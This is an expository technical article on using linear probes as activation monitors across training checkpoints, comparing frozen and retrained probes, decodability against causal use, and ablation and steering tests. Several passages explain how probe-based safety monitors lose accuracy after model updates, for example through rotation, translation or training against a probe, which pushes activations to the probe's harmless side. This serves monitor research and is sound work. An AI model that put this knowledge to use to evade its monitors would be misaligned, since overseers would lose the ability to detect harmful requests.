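# Frozen and Retrained Probes Across Training Checkpoints: What a Model Encodes and What It Uses

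## Probes, checkpoints and the question of what a model uses

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of an input from the numbers a neural network computes while processing that input. Researchers fit probes to find out what information a network carries at some point inside it, such as whether a verb is in the past tense or whether a request is harmful. Probes have also started to be used in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the monitors that Google DeepMind runs on public versions of its Gemini language model. Such a monitor takes very little extra computation, because the model has already computed the numbers the probe uses.

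Developers keep changing a model after they fit a probe to it. Suppose a developer fits a probe for harmful requests in September, and it classifies 95% of test requests correctly. The developer then trains the model further on customer-service conversations, and in October the same probe gets 70% right. The model may no longer separate harmful from harmless requests internally, or it may separate them as well as before in a form the old probe can't detect. Even if the probe still got 95% right, the distinction might no longer affect which requests the model refuses. Developers who fit a probe once, on the original model, assume that later versions will keep the representation it reads stable. Duan (2026) calls this assumption an "implicit contract" in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*

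### From an activation to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer reads the running vector at every token position and adds its result to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is an activation. Training adjusts the model's weights, which determine what each layer computes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training, so the same sentence generally produces different activations at different checkpoints.

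A linear probe takes one activation h and computes a score:

w·h + b

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h, and b is a single number, the bias. The dot product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The list w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score grows as an activation lies further along it. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses three, with w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. A request with activation (1.5, 0.5, 2) scores 3 − 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 2.5, and one with activation (0.2, 1, 0.4) scores 0.4 − 1 + 0.2 − 1 = −1.4. With a threshold at zero, the probe flags the first request but not the second. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^−score) turns the scores into probabilities of harm, about 0.92 and 0.20.

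To fit the probe, a researcher collects requests with known labels, runs them through the model, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights don't change. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced linear probes under that name, for image classifiers, and compared them to thermometers because they measure the model without influencing it.

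The researcher also has to choose which layer and which tokens to probe. Duan reads the last token of the prompt at each of six layers. Kramár and colleagues collect activations at every token from one layer in the middle of the model and combine them into a single score. The simplest way is to average them, but in a long prompt this can dilute a short harmful passage, so they also try probes that keep the highest-scoring tokens. A probe's result therefore depends on where in the model it reads, and a property that is hard to find at one layer may be easy to find at another.

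A probe with thousands of adjustable numbers can match its training examples by accident, so researchers score it on examples that were not used to fit it. For each monitor, Duan fits on 70% of the examples and tests on the rest, after removing exact duplicates and keeping prompts built from the same template on the same side of the split. Kramár and colleagues keep a third set for choosing the threshold, and they use test prompts that differ in kind from the training prompts because real traffic will also differ from the training prompts.

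Accuracy, the share of held-out examples the probe classifies correctly, depends on where the threshold is set. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, because it is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. For example, suppose two harmful requests score 2.5 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score −1.4 and 0.9. Three of the four harmful–harmless pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. With the threshold at zero, accuracy is also 75%. If every score increases by 2, the ranking is the same and AUROC stays at 0.75, but all four scores are now above zero, so the probe flags every request as harmful and accuracy drops to 50%.

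This happens with real probes. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) takes harm probes that separate broad collections of harmful and harmless requests and tests them on 70 harmful and 70 harmless requests about the same topics, such as deploying malware versus analyzing it during an authorized investigation. With each threshold set to catch about 95% of a separate batch of harmful requests, the probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless ones. The probe presumably responds largely to topic, which correlates with harm in the broad collections.

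### What a good score has to beat

A probe learns from labeled examples, so a high score may reflect what it learned from them more than anything the model worked out. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that, in the extreme case, if an activation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. For example, such a probe could learn to detect harmful requests from activations that preserve every word, even if the model hadn't worked out which requests are harmful.

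Hewitt and Liang proposed a control task as a check. Their probes took activations from ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers, and predicted each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so a probe can only get them right by identifying the word and memorizing its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

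| Probe | Source of activations | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained encoder | 96.3 | 20.6 |

On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe and the small neural network tie on accuracy. But the neural network also gets 92.8% of the random tags right, against 71.2% for the linear probe, so its 97.3% on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is a large part of why researchers tend to prefer linear probes. However, a low score from a simple probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. On the harder task of finding which word in a sentence governs which, Hewitt and Liang found that their simplest probes couldn't recover some information.

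The untrained encoder complicates the comparison. It puts random layers on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors, yet a linear probe on it scores within a point of one on the trained model. A word's identity is usually enough for a probe to predict its part of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but objects to control tasks. In real English "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best strategy is memorization and the task hardly resembles language. The paper instead measures how much information about the property is lost when one applies a fixed function to the activation. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) reports that later work found the two criteria almost equivalent. Belinkov also cautions that control tasks suit properties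 of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. This limitation matters more for safety probes, because harmfulness is a property of the whole request.

For such properties the untrained model is the more practical baseline, and probes on it can perform very well. Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers of a digit-recognition network cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post about the OLMo language models, the experimenters compared harmful prompts with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher at the earliest checkpoints, including those near random initialization, although they had expected it to rise during training. In another version of the write-up, *harmfulness directions in olmo 1*, they suspect the probe was exploiting their test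 setup. That seems right, because even a nearly random network that hasn't learned what harm is has activations that depend on the words in the prompt, and harmful prompts use different words from ordinary instructions.

Chance accuracy for a probe can be higher than the rate of blind guessing. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a model several pairings of a name with a task and probe for the task that belongs to one of the names. With 25 possible tasks, blind guessing succeeds 4% of the time. But if the prompt lists six of them, a probe that detects only which tasks appear, and not which name each belongs to, is right one time in six, or 16.7%. They use this stricter figure as chance, so an accuracy of 15% would not show that the probe can match tasks to names, even though it is almost four times the rate of blind guessing.

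### Frozen and retrained probes

A researcher can follow a property through training with a frozen probe, which applies w and b from one checkpoint unchanged to the activations of others. Duan uses the probe to score the same held-out prompts before and after a model update, then subtracts the earlier AUROC from the later one. Because the prompts, labels and probe stay the same, any difference must come from the activations. People commonly take a steady score to mean that the representation has survived and the monitor can stay in use, and a falling score to mean that the model is losing the information.

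The alternative is a retrained probe, where we fit a new w and b at every checkpoint or keep updating them. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) used retrained probes to study BERT, an early transformer language model. They took 58 checkpoints from each of five training runs, going up to two million steps, and fitted new probes for nine language tasks at each checkpoint, 2,610 probes in all. On most tasks the scores climbed steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and more slowly after that. Researchers usually take such a curve to show when the model learns the property.

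Their own data give reasons to be careful with that reading. At step 0, before any training, probes for parts of speech and for coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing) already scored above 60% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. They therefore used the untrained models' scores as controls, much as Hewitt and Liang had used an untrained encoder. They also measured how many bits it takes to transmit the labels together with the probe, which penalizes a probe that needs more complexity to reach its score. By this measure, the encoding of parts of speech kept improving after the F1 score leveled off. The directions found by successive probes also kept changing more than the scores suggested. A retrained probe adapts to such changes, so its score may not show them, while a frozen probe keeps its old direction and can lose accuracy.

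The same choice arises when probes supply the training signal. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains language models to satisfy a probe. The most important comparison, according to its experimenters, is between frozen probes and probes that they update repeatedly as the model changes.

### Decodability and use

Frozen and retrained probes both measure decodability, which is how well a probe of a stated kind can recover a property from activations. The developer with the harmful-request monitor probably wants to know about causal use, which means that changing how the model encodes the property would change some output of the model. Belinkov traces the gap between the two to the probing procedure. Researchers train the model, extract its activations, and fit the probe to those. After the activations are extracted, the model's own task plays no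 part in the measurement, so the probe would get the same score even if every later layer ignored the information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with models that learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some models on nearly 70,000 sentence pairs, filtered from a larger collection so that both main verbs were in the past tense and tense couldn't help a model choose an answer. They trained others on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, then probed all of them for tense. For one typical model, the probe was 82.8% accurate after past-tense-only training and 82.9% after ordinary training, where guessing gives 50%. The filter was imperfect (its tense labels matched those of the standard probing benchmark 89% of the time), so some variation in tense probably remained, but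 that hardly explains why the two accuracies were almost equal.

Much of the tense information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for the same type of model fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance. They tested small models of an older design and left transformers to later work, but the same reasoning applies to transformers, which can also retain information that their current task does not require. A model undergoing further training is in a similar position because it starts with everything it learned in earlier training.

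Decodability is some evidence of use. Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which models tended to make predictions consistent with a property when that property was easy to extract. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening in the model's computation. *Amnesic Probing* (2020), an early example of such a test, erased part-of-speech information from a language model's representations and examined how its word predictions changed. It found that a high probe score didn't mean the model was using the information to predict words. Later researchers have also added directions to activations or swapped in activations from other runs.

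A test of this kind has to specify an output, because a model may use information for one task and not for another. Erasing part-of-speech information, for example, might ruin a model's translations without affecting its guesses at missing words. For harmful requests the obvious output is refusal, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that language models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. Further training could therefore weaken the link between the two while leaving harmfulness as decodable as before. The model would then start complying with requests that the October probe still flags, and it might still call those requests harmful if asked.

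## What frozen and retrained probes measure, worked through in two dimensions

In a real language model, nobody knows in advance which direction encodes a property or what the later layers do with it, so it's hard to tell what a change in a probe's score means. It helps to start with a model small enough that we can choose both. Let s be the property, equal to +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, with the two equally common. The activation has two entries:

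h = s·a + noise

Here a is a vector of length 2, and the noise adds an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to each entry. Harmful requests form a round cloud of points centered on a, and harmless ones form an identical cloud centered on −a. The output is a single number, g·h, which we can think of as a refusal score. The readout vector g stands in for all the later layers.

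At the original checkpoint, let a = (2, 0) and g = (1, 0). A probe fitted on many examples points along a, so take w = (1, 0) and b = 0. Its score is the first entry of h, which is 2 plus noise for harmful requests and −2 plus noise for harmless ones. The probe misclassifies a harmful request only when the noise is below −2, which happens 2.3% of the time. By symmetry, it misclassifies harmless requests at the same rate, so its accuracy is 0.977. In general, the accuracy is Φ(m), where m is the distance along w from the threshold to the center of each cloud, and Φ(m) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below m.

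The scores of a random harmful request and a random harmless one differ by 4 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2 because it contains two independent noise draws. AUROC is therefore Φ(4/√2), or 0.998.

To measure causal use, we keep the noise fixed and change s from −1 to +1. This adds 2a to the activation, so the output changes by 2g·a, which is 4 here. We call this change the swing. When g is perpendicular to a, the swing is zero and the output doesn't depend on s.

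### Rotation

Suppose further training rotates a by an angle θ without changing its length. The frozen probe still reads the first entry of h, where the centers are now 2 cos θ from the threshold, so its accuracy is Φ(2 cos θ). At 60 degrees that is Φ(1), or 0.841, and at 90 degrees it is 0.5. Past 90 degrees the frozen probe does worse than chance. A retrained probe rotates with a, so its accuracy is 0.977 at every angle.

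The effect on the output depends on g. If g rotates by the same angle, g·a is still 2 and the swing is still 4. In that case, after a 90-degree rotation, the frozen probe performs at chance even though refusals depend on harmfulness as much as before.

Real transformers allow this too. The layers read the residual stream by multiplying it by weight matrices, so if we rotate the stream and apply the opposite rotation to those matrices, the two cancel. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) writes this as (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, where h is the residual stream, Q is the rotation and W is a matrix that reads the stream, and notes that only the normalization step can prevent the cancellation. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on the same cancellation. It first moves the normalization's scaling factors into neighboring weights, after which the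 rotation leaves the model's output unchanged. In thousands of dimensions, a random rotation leaves almost every direction nearly perpendicular to where it was. A probe fitted before such a rotation would therefore be close to chance afterwards, even though the model would still write the same text.

Researchers often look for rotation by fitting a probe at each of two checkpoints and comparing the probes' directions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) did this for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, before and after reinforcement learning, with probes that separate reasoning problems from factual questions. The cosine between the old and new probe directions averaged 0.445 across layers (an angle of about 64 degrees), while the retrained probe's AUROC stayed at 1.00.

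However, two probes can point in different directions without any rotation, because many directions can separate two groups that are far apart. Within the base model alone, Nabi compared the probe's direction with the difference between the two groups' average activations. In the middle layers their cosine was as low as 0.73, although both directions separated the groups almost perfectly. The direction between the averages is less free to vary than a fitted probe's, and the cosine between the two checkpoints' average-based directions was also low, at 0.453, so much of the change is probably real. Nabi ran no interventions, so it's unknown whether either model uses the distinction.

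### Disuse, with and without rotation

If a stays at (2, 0) and g turns to (0, 1), the clouds don't move, so both probes stay at 0.977. But g·a is now zero, and so is the swing. The refusal score no longer depends on harmfulness, and neither probe's result reveals this. Between these two directions of g, the model's use of harmfulness weakens gradually as the angle grows. With g at 60 degrees to a, the swing is 2, half of what it was.

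*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a real case in image models that count objects, though it compares layers rather than checkpoints. In the final layer, probes recover the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but replacing the activations at those tokens no longer affects the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations flips the answer even though probes recover little about the count.

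A single change can also cause both rotation and disuse. If a turns by 90 degrees to (0, 2) while g stays at (1, 0), the frozen probe drops to 0.5, the retrained probe stays at 0.977, and the swing is zero. The readout and the frozen probe both still take the first entry of h, which no longer carries any information about s. The frozen probe's failure therefore coincides with a change in what the model uses. If g had turned with a, the probes would have had the same two scores, but the swing would have been 4.

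### Translation

If we add (2, 0) to every activation from the original checkpoint, the harmful center moves to 4 along the probe and the harmless center to 0, while the threshold stays at 0. The probe now flags practically every harmful request but also half of the harmless ones, so accuracy drops to about 0.75. AUROC stays at 0.998 because the ranking is the same. Moving the threshold to 2 brings accuracy back to 0.977.

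A shift of 2 in the other direction gives the same accuracy, but the probe misses half of the harmful requests, which is worse in a safety monitor. Something similar happened in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where training against a frozen probe moved both classes toward the probe's harmless side while they stayed separable.

Accuracy at the old threshold and AUROC are therefore both worth reporting for a frozen probe. A rotation of about 70 degrees also cuts accuracy to 0.75, but it lowers AUROC to 0.83. A retrained probe has an accuracy of 0.977 after either change. The translation leaves the swing at 4 because it adds the same amount to the output for every request. A constant term in the readout could cancel that amount.

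### Loss

If a shrinks to zero while the noise stays the same size, the two clouds coincide, so no probe can do better than 0.5, and the swing is zero whatever g is. If a shrinks only to length 1, both probes score Φ(1), or 0.841. The frozen probe also scored 0.841 after the 60-degree rotation, but the retrained probe stayed at 0.977, so only the retrained probe's accuracy distinguishes this shrinkage from that rotation. Shrinking a lowers accuracy only if a shrinks relative to the noise, so halving the whole activation, noise included, would leave both probes at 0.977.

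*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) applies this reasoning to a method that made properties harder to decode. Because freshly retrained probes lost accuracy too, the paper concludes that the information is gone. That inference is weaker outside the toy model, because simple probes can miss information that is present, as Hewitt and Liang found. Suppose harmful requests form clouds around (5, 0) and (−5, 0), and harmless ones form clouds around (0, 5) and (0, −5). No straight line separates the two pairs, so a linear probe can't exceed 75% accuracy, but a probe that checks which entry is larger in absolute value is almost always right. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a real example, in which a non-linear probe recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

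Several kinds of change can also happen at once. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding and found that a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while one refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. They warn against treating the refitted probe's drop of 0.072 as the information loss and the remaining 0.078 as the rotation. The toy model illustrates why. If we shrink a to length 1 and rotate it by 60 degrees, the retrained probe scores 0.841 and the frozen one 0.691. If we shrink a by the same amount but shift the activations by about 1.27 along the probe instead of rotating a, we get the same two accuracies.

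### Why retraining compensates for these changes

The retrained probe's indifference to rotation and translation follows from a more general fact. Suppose training changes every activation from h to

h′ = Mh + t

where M is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed vector. This is an invertible affine map, and it covers rotations, stretches, shifts and any combination of them. Take any probe (w, b) for the old activations, and build a new one with

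w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and b′ = b − w′·t

For every input, the new probe's score is then

w′·h′ + b′ = w′·(Mh) + w′·t + b − w′·t = w·h + b

The last step holds because w′·(Mh) = wᵀM⁻¹Mh = w·h. Every input keeps its old score, so the best linear probe on the new activations is at least as accurate as the best one on the old. The inverse map, h = M⁻¹(h′ − t), is also affine and invertible, so the same argument in reverse shows that the best probe on the new activations can't be more accurate than the best one on the old. The best accuracy is therefore the same on both sets of activations, and so is the best AUROC.

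In the toy model, rotating a alone has the same effect as rotating the whole activation, because the noise spreads equally in all directions. No invertible affine map of h shrinks a while leaving the noise unchanged, so a retrained probe can detect that change.

Neither probe's score depends on the readout g, so replacing g with any other vector would leave both accuracies unchanged. In a real model, training may change the readout and the activations at the same time, so a probe's score might happen to fall when the model uses the information less, but probing doesn't guarantee this.

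*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) uses the same substitution and proves a near-converse. Suppose two models compute output scores from their final activations with a linear readout, and always produce the same scores. Then an invertible linear map relates their final activations, or an invertible affine map if the readout includes constant terms. A linear probe for one model therefore has an exact counterpart for the other. The theorem assumes that the activations span the whole space and that the readout matrices have full rank, so every direction in the activation affects at least one output.

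The toy model violates the rank assumption. It has one output and a two-dimensional activation, so there is always a direction that has no effect on g's output, which makes complete disuse possible. A language model's final readout produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, usually far more scores than the activation has entries, so every direction probably affects some score. At the final layer, then, disuse generally has to mean disuse for a particular output, such as refusal. The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, because the computation after them isn't linear.

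An affine map at best approximates the change between real checkpoints. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that in Pythia-70m, a small language model, undoing a rotation between training steps 3,000 and 143,000 raised an explained-variance score from −0.86 to 0.73, compared with 0.907 within a single checkpoint. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, rotation alone recovered only about half of the drift, and full recovery also needed some stretching. Leask and Al Moubayed built probes that are invariant to affine changes by writing each direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten activations. They found that in some cases, simple transformations partly explained why a base model's probe did poorly on a fine-tuned version.

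The proof also assumes that nothing penalizes large weights. Researchers often add a ridge penalty, proportional to the squared length of w, to keep a probe from fitting chance patterns in its training data. A rotation doesn't affect the penalty, because w′ is as long as w. But if training shrinks all activations to a tenth of their size, w′ must be ten times longer, which makes the penalty a hundred times larger. A probe with a fixed penalty coefficient can then lose accuracy even though an unpenalized one would not.

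### Removing a direction

Since neither probe's accuracy depends on g, we have to change the activation and look at the output. One way is to remove a direction. For a direction u of length 1, this replaces h with

h − (u·h)u

At the original checkpoint, removing (1, 0) sets the first entry of every activation to zero, and the swing drops from 4 to 0.

Now suppose a and g have both turned by 90 degrees, so that a = (0, 2) and g = (0, 1), and a researcher removes the old probe's direction, (1, 0). This deletes an entry that contains only noise and has zero weight in the readout, so every output stays the same and the swing is still 4. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use harmfulness for refusal. Removing the current direction, (0, 1), reduces the swing to 0. Smaller rotations cause a smaller error of the same kind. Removing the old direction lowers the swing by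 a fraction cos²θ, so after a 60-degree rotation it falls from 4 to 3, and the model appears to depend on harmfulness much less than it does.

The opposite error can occur when a has turned to (0, 2) and g has stayed at (1, 0). Removing the old direction sets every output to zero, which looks like a large effect, but the output contained only noise and the swing was already zero. The test therefore has to measure whether the output's dependence on s changes.

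A retrained probe doesn't necessarily point along a, so the current direction can also be hard to find. Suppose the noise in the second entry has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and let a = (2, 0.2) and g = (1, 0). The two entries are now equally informative, because each center lies two standard deviations from zero in both. The most accurate probe weights each entry by its mean divided by its variance, so w is proportional to (2, 20). Its accuracy is 0.998, but it points about 79 degrees away from a. Removing its direction lowers the swing only from 4 to 3.92, even though the output depends heavily on s.

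In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found this problem in Llama-2-7B with probes that predict people's birth years. An unpenalized least-squares probe's weight along each principal direction of the activations is that direction's covariance with the target divided by its variance, so directions that barely vary can get large weights from small or accidental correlations. A ridge penalty adds to the denominator, which limits these weights. To test a probe's direction, the researchers replaced one person's activation along it with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade moved toward the second person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 with the unpenalized probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with a ridge penalty chosen for its effect on this test.

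In Llama, a check on held-out data would have flagged the unpenalized probe, whose error was 0.38 compared with about 0.28 for the ridge probe. But in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, the unpenalized probe was more accurate on held-out data and still had almost no effect on the output. The experiments include only one language model, and the theory covers regression, whereas most safety probes are classifiers. Still, an unpenalized probe may be a poor choice for finding the direction to remove, even though it is the natural choice for measuring whether information survives.

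The table below uses rotations of 90 degrees and a translation of 2 along the probe. The last two columns give the swing before and after removal, and "current direction" means the direction of a, not that of a retrained probe. The two rotations have the same probe scores, and only removing the current direction distinguishes them. Removing the old direction changes the swing only in the translation row, so a null result from that test is weak evidence of disuse.

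| Situation | Frozen accuracy | Retrained accuracy | Swing when removing the old direction | Swing when removing the current direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, readout turns too | 0.5 | 0.977 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 0 |
| Translation | 0.75 | 0.977 | 4 → 0 | 4 → 0 (same direction) |
| Disuse, no rotation | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 (same direction) |
| Rotation with disuse | 0.5 | 0.977 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
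| Loss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 → 0 | No direction left to remove |

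## Causal tests of whether a direction is used, and how they fail

To test causal use in a real model, a researcher has to estimate the direction that encodes the property, decide how and by how much to change the activation, and pick an output that should respond. A bad choice at any step can hide a real dependence or produce an effect when no dependence exists.

### Ablation and erasure

Ablation asks whether an output needs the encoded property. The removal step from the two-dimensional example also has a partial version, which replaces each activation h with

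h − α(v·h)v

where v has length 1 and α is the fraction of the component along v to delete. To remove several perpendicular directions, one subtracts the component along each.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, used this test to find out whether models trained on both images and text rely on image-related representations when they reason about space from text alone. For Chameleon-7B, they took v to be the difference between the average text-token embedding and the average image-token embedding. Removing v at layer 5 lowered accuracy on a text-only navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on Boolean expressions by 5.6 points. The Boolean task is a control for general damage, which would probably have lowered both scores.

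Removing any direction disturbs the model a little, but none of 101 random directions had as large an effect as v. However, a random direction of length 1 may carry very little of the activation, so that removing it barely changes anything. A stricter control, over the first eight layers, used directions that removed as much of the activation's squared length as v did. Removing v reduced performance on the spatial task by 15.2 points more than on the control task, while the average difference for the matched directions was −1.9 points.

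Removing one direction often leaves the property readable from others. Amnesic probing (2020) therefore fits a linear classifier, removes its direction, fits another classifier to what is left, and repeats until no linear classifier beats chance. If the model's output still doesn't change, the output doesn't depend on any information about the property that a linear classifier could read at that site. Removing dozens of directions can do damage whatever they encode, so the researcher has to compare any change in output with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

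### The best direction for reading a property

An accurate probe can put large weights on directions that barely vary, which makes its own direction a poor choice for ablation. Haufe and colleagues described another cause, correlated noise, in 2014 work on brain recordings. Suppose an activation has two entries, s + n and n, where s is the property (+1 or −1) and n is noise that the entries share. If n is large, the first entry alone is a poor guide to s. But the first entry minus the second is exactly s, so the best probe is w = (1, −1). It puts as much weight on the second entry as on the first, although the second contains only noise, because that weight cancels the noise in the first.

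When s changes from −1 to +1, the activation moves by (2, 0), which is 45 degrees away from the probe's direction w. If the output depends only on the first entry, removing w only halves the effect of s on the output, while removing the direction (1, 0) eliminates it.

We can get from the probe's weights to the direction of movement by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the activations:

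a = Cov(h)w

If n has variance 1, the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the product is (1, 0), as it should be. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls w the filter and a the pattern. The simplest estimate of the pattern is the difference between the two classes' average activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) had already recommended patterns for image classifiers, because the weights of a linear classifier predicted whether a concept was present but gave the wrong direction for it.

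Patterns are also more stable than weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted each probe five times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and compared the two least similar versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the median cosine between them was 0.82 for the weights and 0.99 for both the pattern and the difference between averages. This matters for comparisons between checkpoints because the direction of a probe's weights can vary this much even between fits to the same checkpoint.

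LEACE, a concept-erasure method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, uses both kinds of direction. For a property with two classes, it amounts to replacing h with

h − [w·(h − m) / (w·d)] d

Here m is the average activation, d is the difference between the class averages, and w = Cov(h)⁻¹d is the direction of a least-squares probe. The probe measures how much of the property an activation contains, and the edit subtracts that amount along d. This makes the class averages equal, since their difference becomes d − d = 0. No linear probe trained on the edited activations can then reach a lower training loss than one that ignores them. Unlike amnesic probing, the edit needs only one pass, but a later non-linear layer might still recover the property.

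The direction the model uses need not be w or d. In the example above, the model could subtract the second entry from the first, in which case its readout would match the probe's weights, or it could ignore both entries.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the parts of the activations that align with a probe are also the parts that affect the model's output. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a probe that separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They split the activations with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes to each one affected the model's preference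 for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

They then removed sets of features by subtracting each one's contribution from the activation:

| What they removed | Answers that flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1 |
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1 |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8 |
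| 16 random features | 0.7 |

The random features are a weak control because most of them were hardly active, so removing them changed almost nothing. The comparison between the two middle rows is more convincing. The probe-aligned features made up 13.9% of the activation's length and the others 5.7%, yet removing the probe-aligned ones flipped fewer answers. But the probe does contain useful information about which features matter. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's score, rather than by alignment alone, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers.

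Ablating a direction can flip a model's answers even if the model still uses truth. In a run on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", which could happen if the ablation made the model less likely to answer "True" regardless of the statement. Accuracy also fell, from 40.3% to 33.0%. If half the statements were true, the model answered "True" more often for false statements than for true ones, by 19 percentage points before the ablation and 34 after, so its answers came to depend more on truth. Ablation experiments should therefore report the output separately for each value of the property.

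### Pushing along a direction

Steering asks whether a push along v can change the output. It replaces h with

h + λv

where λ sets the size of the push. A successful push shows that the later layers respond to v. It doesn't show that the model normally varies its activations along v to carry the property, so steering can succeed with a direction that ablation would show to be unnecessary.

How much a push achieves depends on the prompt as well as on the direction. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure the total probability of the tokens that express a concept, such as "cannot" for refusal. For a small push v, they show that this probability changes by approximately

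σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv)

The matrix J converts a small change in the activation into changes in the scores of all tokens. The list r has a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation both weight each token by its current probability. The first factor is large if the push changes the relative scores of likely tokens. The last factor, the correlation, is positive if the concept's tokens tend to gain more than the others.

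The middle factor depends only on the prompt. If the concept's tokens have total probability q, this factor equals √(q(1 − q)). It is 0.5 when q is one half and 0.01 when q is one in ten thousand, so the same push can have one-fiftieth of the effect on a prompt where the concept is unlikely. In tests on four language models and 50 concepts, a low first factor reduced the effect by 84% and a low middle factor reduced it by 95%. A low correlation could make the push suppress the concept.

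Shafran and Geva also found that the output was sensitive mainly to a small set of directions, effectively 23 to 47 depending on the model, and that this set changed with the context. Differences between class averages had 26.4% more influence on the output than probe directions did. When they restricted a probe to the sensitive directions, its median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while its accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%.

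A steering experiment can therefore find no effect for several reasons. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the model gave no truthful answers in the tested condition before the push, so the experiment could only have detected an increase. The first pushes were also small, at most 8.6% of the typical length of an activation. Pushing every example the same way could also make gains on some examples cancel losses on others, so another version of the experiment used the correct answer to set the sign of each push.

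A positive control can show whether a method works at all in a given setup. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) planned in advance to steer at the position where the model gives its answer, where a working method should be able to change that answer. A push of 40% of the activation's length changed none of 400 answers, so the paper draws no conclusion from its steering results about whether the model uses the direction.

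The same care is needed with *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), the largest steering study across training. It tested six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints each. At every checkpoint, Xun fitted a new probe for whether an answer was correct, pushed activations along the probe's direction, and measured the gap between the correct answer's score and the best competing score. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every checkpoint. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect of the push was within the range produced by random directions of the same length at the same layer. About two of the 48 would fall outside that range by chance, so the five exceptions are not strong evidence that the models use the probe's direction.

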